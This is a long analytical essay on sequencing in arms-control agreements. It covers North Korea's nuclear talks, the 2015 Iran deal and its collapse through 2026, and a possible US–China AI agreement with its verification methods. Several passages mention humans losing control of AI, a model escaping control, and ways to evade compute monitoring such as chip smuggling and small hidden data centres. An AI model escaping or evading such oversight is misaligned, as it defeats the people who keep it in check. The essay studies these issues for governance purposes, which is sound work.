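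In April 2018 Bolton proposed Libya's disarmament as the model for North Korea. North Korea's foreign ministry had described the Libyan deal in March 2011 as a trick to disarm a country before attacking it. In May 2018 Kim Kye Gwan, who had led North Korea's delegation in 2007, rejected Bolton's comparison and added that Libya had only been starting on a bomb, while North Korea already had nuclear weapons. Gaddafi's fall helps explain why American promises of security achieved so little at Hanoi, but not why North Korea wanted the bomb, since it had tested two before he fell.

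### Did the design fail?

Most of the steps that the two sides actually exchanged were easy to reverse.

| Step | Who took it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing Yongbyon, 1994 and 2007 | North Korea | It restarted work in 2003 and 2009 |
| Disabling plants, 2007–2008 | North Korea | It repaired them after the talks failed |
| Handing over operating records, 2008 | North Korea | Irreversible |
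| Supplying fuel oil | United States and partners | They could stop deliveries but not recover the oil |
| Building new reactors | United States and partners | They abandoned the site and lost the money |
| Removal from the terrorism list, 2008 | United States | It put North Korea back in 2017 |

The 1994 freeze is the best evidence for the step-by-step method. It kept Yongbyon's plutonium out of bombs for eight years, and it was easy to monitor because the reactor was sealed. The method worked again in 2007, once North Korea's frozen funds at Banco Delta Asia had been transferred.

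The exchange of steps broke down over disclosure. North Korea refused access to the waste sites in 1993, resisted an early accounting in 2002, refused sampling in 2008 and offered no full declaration in 2019. Either a determination to keep its bombs or a fear of attack could explain this behavior.

Other evidence suggests that the two sides had incompatible aims. North Korea worked on enrichment during the freeze, and American officials concluded that it had helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007. But the United States never delivered the promised reactors on time, so it is unclear whether North Korea would have disarmed if it had. In 1994 North Korea had at most one or two bombs and might have given up the programme for large enough concessions. By 2019 it had tested six nuclear devices and missiles able to reach American cities, and a better-drafted agreement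 would probably have produced only a longer freeze.

### A freeze first again, in 2026

In June 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, proposed to Trump that the short-term goal be to stop North Korea from making more nuclear material, exporting weapons and improving its long-range missiles, with disarmament left for later. Trump answered that it "could be one way", according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee says Trump open to considering phased approach* (2026). Lee estimated that North Korea was making enough material for 10 to 20 weapons a year, and said that its military cooperation with Russia had sharply weakened sanctions. The United States therefore has less to offer in sanctions relief than it had at Hanoi, and each year of delay increases the number of weapons North Korea would keep under a freeze.

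The South Korean scholar Moon Chung-in went further, telling Bahk (*Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks*, 2026) that Pyongyang would reject any talks about denuclearisation and that elimination could come only after suspension and reductions. Washington's aim became less clear. In May the White House announced that Trump and Xi shared the goal of denuclearising North Korea (Arms Control Association, *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization*, 2026). In August the State Department left the goal out of its account of a call with Seoul (Park, *North Korea denuclearization missing from US readout*, 2026). A day later an American official said there was "no change" in policy (The Korea Times, *US official says 'no change' in US policy toward N. Korea*, 2026).

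Trump offered to meet Kim during a November visit to Asia but left without a meeting, according to Euronews' *North Korea leader highlights security after Trump talks no-show* (2026). Kim has said that for talks to happen, Washington must drop its "hostile policy" and respect North Korea's status as a nuclear state. Those terms would require the United States to make its largest concession before negotiations began.

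On November 25 Kim toured two factories for nuclear material, one new and one being expanded, and called the country's growing arsenal "an irreversible reality", according to NPR's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). A South Korean minister had counted four enrichment plants in 2025. Enrichment plants are much harder to monitor from outside than the reactor North Korea froze in 1994, and state media did not reveal where the two factories are. North Korea would have to disclose their locations before anyone could check that they had stopped operating.

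## Iran: the 2015 nuclear deal and its collapse

Unlike North Korea, Iran never left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was already inspecting its enrichment plants when serious talks began in 2013. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, and American officials thought it could make enough material for one bomb within two or three months, an interval known as the breakout time. The negotiators disagreed about how much enrichment Iran could keep and when other countries would lift their sanctions.

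### The interim deal of 2013

On November 24, 2013, Iran agreed on a Joint Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The American Society of International Law described it as a freeze in exchange for temporary sanctions relief, renewable after six months. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent. It diluted half of its stock enriched to nearly 20 per cent and converted the rest into a form that is harder to enrich further. Inspectors could visit its two main enrichment plants every day.

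In return, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money in eight instalments, two of which depended on its progress with the dilution. No instalment exceeded $550 million, so the six powers never risked much at once. They also kept their main sanctions on oil and banking, which gave Iran a reason to finish the negotiations.

One Western concession, allowing Iran to enrich uranium, was harder to take back. The Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, but the interim deal, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, stated that the final deal would include "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". The parties extended the interim deal until they completed the final one, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on July 14, 2015.

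### The calendar of the 2015 deal

The negotiators wrote the order of steps into a separate annex, published by the European Union's diplomatic service as EEAS's *Annex V*.

| Date | Iran | Other parties | Who carried more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day: October 18, 2015 | Begins its reductions | Publish the legal framework for lifting sanctions | Iran |
| Implementation Day: January 16, 2016 | Has completed its first reductions, as the agency verifies | Lift the main nuclear sanctions | The United States and Europe |
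| Transition Day: October 18, 2023, at the latest | Seeks to ratify stronger inspection rules | Lift further sanctions | The United States and Europe |
| Termination Day: October 18, 2025 | Other limits continue | Security Council closes the case; snapback expires | The United States and Europe |
| January 2026 | Main limit on centrifuge numbers ends | No further step | The United States and Europe |
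| January 2031 | Limits on the stockpile and enrichment level end | No further step | The United States and Europe |

Iran took the first risk by acting before it received the new sanctions relief. In the three months after Adoption Day, it removed about 13,000 centrifuges, shipped about 11,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. But the centrifuges were stored in Iran under the agency's seal, so only the reactor core was a permanent loss.

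Implementation Day shifted risk to the other parties, because they could reimpose sanctions but could not recover the money Iran had gained. The US Treasury estimated that Iran gained about $50 billion in usable foreign assets, and Iran could also sell oil freely again.

Before Iran received sanctions relief, the International Atomic Energy Agency had to certify only that it had completed a finite list of physical steps, such as removing a set number of centrifuges. The agency did not have to show that Iran had no secret plant. The parties also did not make relief depend on a full account of Iran's past weapons research. In December 2015 the agency reported that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with some work continuing until 2009, and its board closed the investigation. A demand for a similar account had helped break the 1994 agreement with North Korea.

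According to Arent Fox's *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018), Transition Day, one of the deal's later dates, would come after eight years, or sooner if the agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Doubts about hidden work therefore could not delay the next stage beyond that. This protected Iran from waiting indefinitely for certification, but it let the other parties' safeguards expire even if those doubts remained.

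### How the limits lengthened breakout

| | Before the 2013 deal | Under the 2015 deal | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Centrifuges installed** | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | Roughly 20,000, many of them faster models |
| **Enriched uranium** | About 10,000 kg, mostly low-enriched | 300 kg | Several tonnes, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent |
| **Highest enrichment level** | Nearly 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 60 per cent |
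| **Breakout time** | Two to three months | About a year | Probably about a week |

Engineers measure enrichment in units of separative work. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units when starting from natural uranium, and each of Iran's older centrifuges provided roughly 0.9 units a year. The 5,060 permitted machines could therefore provide about 4,550 units a year and would have needed about 13 months to make enough for a bomb.

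The stockpile limit mattered just as much. Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes nearly three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with a large stock could make a bomb much sooner. A bomb would have required more than 1,000 kilograms of this material, and under the deal Iran could keep only 300.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The agency estimates that about 42 kilograms of it, if enriched further, is enough for one bomb, and by that measure Iran had enough for ten by June 2025. Breakout time covers only this further enrichment, and building a usable weapon would take longer.

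### Inspecting undeclared sites

Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. If Iran objected to a visit, the 2015 deal set a time limit:

1. The agency makes a formal request, and it and Iran have 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle its concerns.
2. If they fail, a joint commission of the deal's eight participants has seven days to advise on what Iran must do. Five votes are enough.
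3. Iran has three days to comply.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could supply the five votes even if Iran, Russia and China all objected. Critics pointed out that 24 days would give Iran time to clean a site, and that the earlier exchange of questions had no fixed deadline.

Delayed access does not always prevent inspectors from detecting nuclear material. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there several months later and still found traces of processed uranium, although Iran had emptied the site. Delay would matter more for work that involves no nuclear material, such as computer modelling or small tests with ordinary explosives.

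The agency is not known to have used the 24-day procedure. In 2020, Iran refused the agency access to two other places for months, until the two sides negotiated a visit. That dispute concerned suspected activities from long before the deal, but it showed that a deadline did not guarantee quick access.

### A sanctions vote that no one could veto

Snapback solved a problem that had divided Baruch and Gromyko in 1946, namely how to punish a violator that has a friend with a veto. The negotiators kept the veto but reversed the question before the Security Council. The Council endorsed the deal in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), under which snapback worked in this order:

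1. A participant notifies the Council that another has seriously failed to perform its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions relief in force.
3. If it does not, the old UN sanctions return automatically.

The United States, Britain or France could veto the resolution needed to keep the old sanctions on Iran lifted, so Russia could not use its veto to prevent their return, as it could with new sanctions. Including the deal's own dispute procedure, the process could take little more than two months.

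Snapback restored all the UN sanctions at once, so the penalty could not be matched to the size of the violation. Iran also warned in the agreement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments. A government that used snapback over a small violation might therefore lose both the limits on Iran's nuclear program and the inspections.

Iran had no equivalent remedy if the United States reimposed sanctions. It could complain to the joint commission and then reduce its own compliance, but no procedure could make banks and oil buyers return.

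### American withdrawal and Iran's response

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on May 8, 2018. The agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the limits, except for slightly exceeding the heavy water limit twice in 2016. Trump objected mainly to the expiry dates, Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The United States reimposed sanctions in August and November.

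Iran kept to the nuclear limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some trade. It then began to breach them in announced steps, about 60 days apart:

| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the stockpile limit, then enriches above 3.67 per cent |
| September 2019 | Drops limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain |
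| January 2020 | Declares that it will observe no limit on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 per cent |
| February 2021 | Stops applying the Additional Protocol |
| April 2021 | Begins enriching to 60 per cent |

Iran's early breaches were action for action in reverse, with Iran gradually abandoning its commitments to put pressure on the United States over sanctions. It offered to undo each step in return for economic relief. Inspectors could still see most of what Iran was doing, so the breaches also served as signals.

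Ending implementation of the Additional Protocol was more damaging, because inspectors could no longer monitor the production of centrifuge parts. Iran and the agency agreed on a temporary arrangement under which cameras kept running but Iran held the recordings. Iran would hand them over if Washington lifted sanctions and erase them otherwise. This let Iran withhold information without immediately destroying it, but a country's promise to store evidence about itself is weak protection. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

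### Who should return first

In February 2021 Khamenei demanded that the United States lift its sanctions first. President Joe Biden refused, but indirect talks on restoring the deal began in Vienna that April. The negotiators soon moved from discussing whether one side should act first to discussing how to interleave the two sides' steps.

In February 2022, diplomats described to Reuters a draft agreement to restore the deal. Iran would first stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent in return for access to about $7 billion frozen in South Korea. It would also release Western prisoners. Once both sides had confirmed these steps, the main sanctions relief would begin, leading to a "Re-Implementation Day" one to three months later. Iran would therefore have received cash before the United States eased its oil sanctions.

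The negotiators came close to settling the order of steps, but other disputes remained. Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave the deal again under a later president, which Biden could not give. It also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to close its investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites before the deal resumed. The talks stalled in September 2022.

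Delay had also reduced the benefit of returning to the deal. Iran could put its faster centrifuges into storage, but its engineers would still know how to build and run them. American officials expected that the breakout time would now be less than a year, even under the old limits.

### Strikes, snapback and a cancelled inspection agreement

On June 12, 2025, the agency's board declared that Iran was violating its inspection obligations. Iran responded by announcing another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it declared to the agency that day. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and they never saw the plant, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the bombing on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to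 be operating.

Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. On August 28, Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure, but offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On September 9, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, including at the bombed sites. The Europeans did not think this was enough. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions relief, and the UN sanctions returned on September 28.

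Snapback worked as intended in that Russia and China, which both called it legally void, could not stop it. But it did not bring inspectors back. According to Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement after the agency's board passed a critical resolution that November. FDD (2025), an American research group critical of the 2015 deal, noted that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi had already argued that the return of UN sanctions made the agreement invalid.

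The deadline contributed to this result, because the Europeans would lose the right to use snapback on October 18 and had little time to see whether the Cairo agreement would lead to inspections. A right without an expiry date, or an agreed extension, might have let them wait. Iran could have gained time by accepting the Europeans' offer, but it would have had to disclose, only weeks after being bombed, where its uranium was.

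### War and another order of steps in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. The memorandum that Trump and Iran's president signed in June put economic and military steps before talks on a final deal. According to the text in Axios' *READ* (2026), those talks could start only once the two sides had begun to carry out five provisions: the ceasefire, the end of the American naval blockade, the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, waivers for Iranian oil sales and the release of frozen funds.

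Washington would lift the blockade in proportion to the shipping that Iran allowed through the strait, which both sides could measure by counting ships. The nuclear part of the exchange was much harder to check. Iran promised to maintain the "status quo" of its programme during the talks, but inspectors had no access to the bombed plants and so could not establish what the status quo was.

The memorandum was also vague about money. It promised to make the frozen funds available when it was implemented but left the procedure for later negotiation.

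The ceasefire broke down about two weeks later, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). The dispute over whether inspectors should return before or after a final deal was still unresolved.

In November, Qatar proposed a much shorter sequence. Washington would lift its blockade and release some funds as Iran admitted inspectors to the bombed sites, and the strait would reopen on the second day, according to Croucher's *Trump says no Iran deal* (2026). Neither side would have to perform long before the other. But Trump said on November 12 that the United States did not need a deal, and on December 1 that it was no longer seeking one, according to CGTN's *Trump says US no longer seeking Iran agreement as Middle East tensions* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald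 Trump* reported that a few days later he described Washington as "waiting" on Iran but announced no new talks.

Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. They did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that the agency's figure of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium dates from the day the 2025 bombing began, and that the agency can no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location. In November the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

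### Was the order sound?

Supporters of the 2015 deal argue that its sequence worked and that American politics destroyed it. The inspection record is good evidence for the first claim. Iran made its reductions before receiving the main sanctions relief, the International Atomic Energy Agency verified them, and Iran kept to the central limits for more than three years, including a year after the United States withdrew.

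The record covers only the early years, when Iran had the most to gain by complying. American politics also shaped the deal's design. President Barack Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and he suspended many sanctions through waivers that a president had to renew every few months. Trump therefore had regular opportunities to end the relief without anyone's consent. The waivers helped the United States respond if Iran cheated, but gave Iran little protection if American policy changed.

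None of the deal's main nuclear limits had expired when the United States withdrew in 2018, so the expiry dates that critics blame cannot directly explain the collapse. They did, however, give opponents a reason to leave while sanctions could still hurt Iran. Even Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero by the thirteenth to fifteenth year, as Iran installed faster centrifuges, which supports the critics' objection to the dates. If the United States had stayed, it would have had several years to negotiate an extension, though Iran would have wanted something in return.

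The complaint that sanctions relief came too early is weaker. Most of the relief took effect on a single day, after Iran had made its nuclear reductions but long before the restrictions were due to end. Yet the United States regained much of its leverage when it reimposed sanctions. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million, but Iran still did not accept stricter terms. Granting relief in smaller instalments would have reduced the amount Iran could keep after a violation, but it would also have given Iran less reason to ship out its uranium at the start.

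### Did inspection help the attackers?

Iran told IAEA members in November 2026 that it had no "solid guarantee" that information from inspections "would not be used for further attacks". It pointed out that the United States sits on the agency's board and was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

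No public evidence shows that inspectors passed secret targeting information to Israel or the United States before the 2025 strikes. The attackers did not need inspectors to find the main plants, because an Iranian opposition group had exposed Natanz in 2002 and Western leaders had revealed Fordow in 2009. The agency's regular reports, which member governments could read, described the number and type of centrifuges at each plant and the size of the uranium stock. Those details may have helped planners decide which buildings mattered, but public records do not show how much they added to what planners knew from satellite images and spying.

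Iran's fear is more reasonable now than it would have been in 2015. Inspectors who returned to the bombed sites would learn what survived and where Iran moved its uranium, and an attacker would want that information. American intelligence used inspections for its own purposes in Iraq. Iran has also seen that admitting inspectors did not prevent an attack, since Natanz and Fordow were both under inspection when the bombing began.

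The attacks also left the United States and Israel knowing less about Iran's enriched uranium. Before June 2025 the agency regularly checked Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and could say how large it was. The four Western powers now complain that it has been unable to do so for a year and a half, and Iran may regard their uncertainty as a deterrent, much as North Korea did in 1994.

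## What the United States and China would each have to give up in an AI agreement

An AI agreement would have to cover things that are harder to measure and seal than Iran's enriched uranium. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone with enough suitable chips can copy and run. Some methods for making a better model exist only in engineers' heads. Chips and data centres are physical, so many proposals for checking compliance focus on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems.

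The United States describes itself as the leading power. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, called it "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology" (BIS 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. By the American description, China would be the lagging power and would have the usual reason to want the American lead reduced before opening its own laboratories to inspection.

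### Concessions that each side could take back

| Concession | Who would make it | What it could take back | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or cap on the best models | United States | The limit itself | Time the rival used to catch up |
| Selling advanced chips | United States | Permission for future sales | Chips already delivered |
| Renting out chips in data centres abroad | United States | Access to the machines | Models already trained on them |
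| Sharing training methods or weights | United States | Nothing | Everything it shared |
| Inspectors in data centres | China | Future visits | What inspectors had seen |
| Declaration of chip stocks | China | Future updates | The figures it had given |
| Access to state laboratories | China | Future visits | Knowledge of methods and military projects |

Relaxing export controls is the American concession most like easing the sanctions on Iran, because the United States can loosen the controls by licence and tighten them again. But chip sales are harder to reverse than rentals. Suppose the United States sells China 100,000 chips in January in return for inspections that begin in June. If China then refuses the inspectors, it keeps the chips for the rest of their working lives. If the United States had instead let Chinese companies rent the chips until June, it could end the rental, and China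 would keep only what it had produced in those months. Renting is therefore safer for the United States, but it is worth less to China because an American decision could stop a training run halfway through.

In November 2026 the United States also restricted chip rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Washington could now offer to ease these restrictions too in a negotiation, whether or not it intends to.

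A pause would be easy to end, but it might reduce the American lead less than China expected. Engineers could keep improving their methods on smaller machines while the largest ones stood idle, then train a much better model when the pause ended. The United States would also be promising restraint on behalf of the private companies that own its leading models. It faced a related problem in the chemical weapons talks, where constitutional limits on searches made private factories harder to open to inspectors than government ones.

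China would mostly have to give up information. A list of its chips would show how well it had coped with American export controls, including how many chips it had smuggled in or made itself. The list would lose much of its value within a few years as newer chips replaced those on it. What inspectors learned in a state laboratory might stay useful for longer, especially if the same staff worked on military projects. Managed access could keep inspectors away from some of this work, but it would help less if they needed to know what the chips were computing, since the computation itself might be secret.

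Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a great deal of electricity. Their interiors are more sensitive than their locations. Some American strategists have proposed that rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. A government that took this idea seriously would hesitate to show foreigners its data centres' power and cooling systems.

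### Measuring the lead

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They add that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

Each measure counts something different, which is part of the difficulty. A lag in test scores is the time between one country's model reaching a score and the other country's best model matching it. It covers only the skills tested, and usually only released models. If an American company keeps its best model private for four months, the real lead may be four months longer than the published one. A count of chips indicates how large a model each country could train next and how many copies it could run, but not how good its engineers are.

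The length of the lead affects how much the leading power can risk. Suppose it pauses for six months and later discovers that its rival kept working at full speed. If it started twelve months ahead, it would still lead by about six months, but if it started only three months ahead, it would now be three months behind. A power with a short lead therefore has more reason to insist that inspections be working before it pauses, or that both sides pause on the same day.

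A short gap makes the American advantage less frightening to the lagging power, and so makes early inspection easier for it to accept. But a short gap also means that its own laboratories contain more worth stealing. It could therefore come to prefer either inspection first or disarmament first.

If it is unclear which country is ahead in AI, both governments may make the same demand. They may both ask for inspection first if both believe they are ahead, or for limits on the other side first if both believe they are behind. Inspection could correct these mistakes, but it would also reveal the weakness of the government that was behind, as Khrushchev feared in 1955.

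### Would a power that expected to win accept monitoring?

Some writers believe that the first country to build AI far more capable than humans could dominate all the others. A government that expected to be first would have little reason to accept limits, or to admit inspectors who might help its rival catch up. Rendall and colleagues note that President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026 his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

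Rendall and colleagues reply that racing has three dangers even for the leader. A rival might overtake it. The race might start a war, since fear of a sudden shift in power could make states quick to act in a crisis. Humans might also lose control of the AI, which would harm the winner as much as the loser. Rendall and colleagues also cite doubts that any lead would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would have difficulty overcoming the countermeasures protecting a rival's nuclear forces, and others think espionage would soon erase an advantage.

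The danger of losing control of AI can make a deal possible between two governments that both expect to do well in a race. Suppose the winner would get everything in dispute, worth 100, and the loser nothing. The United States thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and China thinks it has a 50 per cent chance. The United States will want at least 80 from an agreement and China at least 50, but there is only 100 to divide. Now suppose both think there is a 30 per cent chance that a race would end with humans losing control and both countries getting nothing. Each minimum falls by 30 per cent, to 56 for the United States and 35 for China, so an agreement can now satisfy both.

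| What the governments believe | American minimum | Chinese minimum | Total wanted | Available from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of losing control | 80 | 50 | 130 | 100 |
| 30% risk in a race, none under a deal | 56 | 35 | 91 | 100 |
| The same, but only the United States believes it | 56 | 50 | 106 | 100 |
| 30% risk in a race, 15% under a deal | 56 | 35 | 91 | 85 |

Only the second row allows a deal. In the third row, only the United States is afraid, and that is not enough because China still wants half. In the last row, both governments are afraid, but the agreement removes only half the danger, perhaps because neither can tell whether the other has stopped. Better monitoring could reduce the remaining danger and make the deal worthwhile. The best reason for a leading power to accept inspectors is that being careful at home cannot protect it from a dangerous model in a foreign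 laboratory.

The reply depends on what governments believe, and the American evidence is mixed. Bessent said in September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*). But in June he had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government can hold both views, but believing that China getting ahead is the biggest risk makes it less willing to slow down.

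### What the two governments have agreed

At Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes these terms from a White House fact sheet that did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

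The channel requires little of either government, since neither has to limit its models or admit inspectors. Using it could still hurt a government, because warning its rival about a model that had escaped control would also reveal that one of its own laboratories had built such a model.

The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, wanted to go further and "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

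Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American chip rule took effect. According to the BIS announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening chip controls while he prepared the talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the meeting.

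According to the official Chinese account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to work out joint safety measures, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). That promise would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can see a missile launch but not whether an officer considered the decision or simply approved a computer's recommendation.

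These exchanges have not yet become a dispute about which obligations come first. China's foreign ministry did not make easier access to chips a condition when it said on September 28 that it was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In The Straits Times's account of his November speech, Bessent did not demand inspection first either. Either government could still make such a demand once the talks turn to actual limits.

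The United States and China already disagree about who should govern AI. The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing it. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. This would complicate a staged agreement, because Washington would probably refuse to let an international body decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin.

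### Lessons from the Baruch Plan

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), as Hatz summarises them, see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. After the shock of the atomic bomb, people took seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the loss of support for international control to Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Their lesson for AI is partly hopeful, since another shock might briefly make ambitious agreements possible. They also warn that secrecy can damage a government's own deliberations and the trust it needs from others. But they acknowledge that it is hard to learn from a single case.

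Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will likewise reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

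The warning is sound, but a fairer plan might have failed too, because Stalin was already building a bomb. An AI agreement that treated China fairly would remove one reason to refuse, but neither government would gain a reason to stop if it still expected to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, that an international body should control the dangerous technology itself. They concede that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty. The American government would also have to hand over the work of private companies, whereas in 1946 it owned the bomb plants.

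Critics of the nuclear analogy emphasise that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop most of it, and that it changes quickly. Governments also disagree about its dangers, whereas in 1945 everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima. Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out that even the comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they are not radioactive, and controls on chips may fail if someone releases the weights of a finished model.

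Hatz answers that comparing the two technologies can be useful even when they differ, because it can show which policies would not transfer. Baker (2023) is more optimistic about the practical problem, arguing that governments could make AI no harder to verify than nuclear weapons if they concentrated on chips and developed the inspection methods in advance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, also calls for verification research that both governments could trust. Such research could begin before either side agreed to any limits, as the seismologists' work did two decades before the 1996 test ban treaty.

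## Proposed orders of steps for an AI agreement

A government that wants working inspections before it accepts limits on AI may have to wait for someone to develop the inspection method. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposed US–Chinese channel for AI incidents, which needs no such method. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to also use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

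### What inspectors could check now

Outside observers can find the largest data centres without the host's help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), measures a site's size in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. They think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

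Much of the difference comes from electricity use. Each H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling and need large transmission lines that satellites can photograph. A site with 1,000 draws 0.7 megawatts, about as much as a large office building.

Sales records could lead inspectors to smaller sites, but smuggling makes the records unreliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Those two figures differ by 900,000 chips, enough for nine sites of 100,000 each.

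An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without special tools, someone standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating.

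An inspector can, however, confirm that a chip has no power. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Better verification tools would let them reopen. A shutdown would be expensive, because many of the chips also run existing AI services.

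### Methods that need more work

Slowing the connections between chips would be a fairly simple improvement, since Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could let each group of 128 chips communicate freely but link the groups with slow cables. The data centre could then run existing models but could not efficiently train large new ones.

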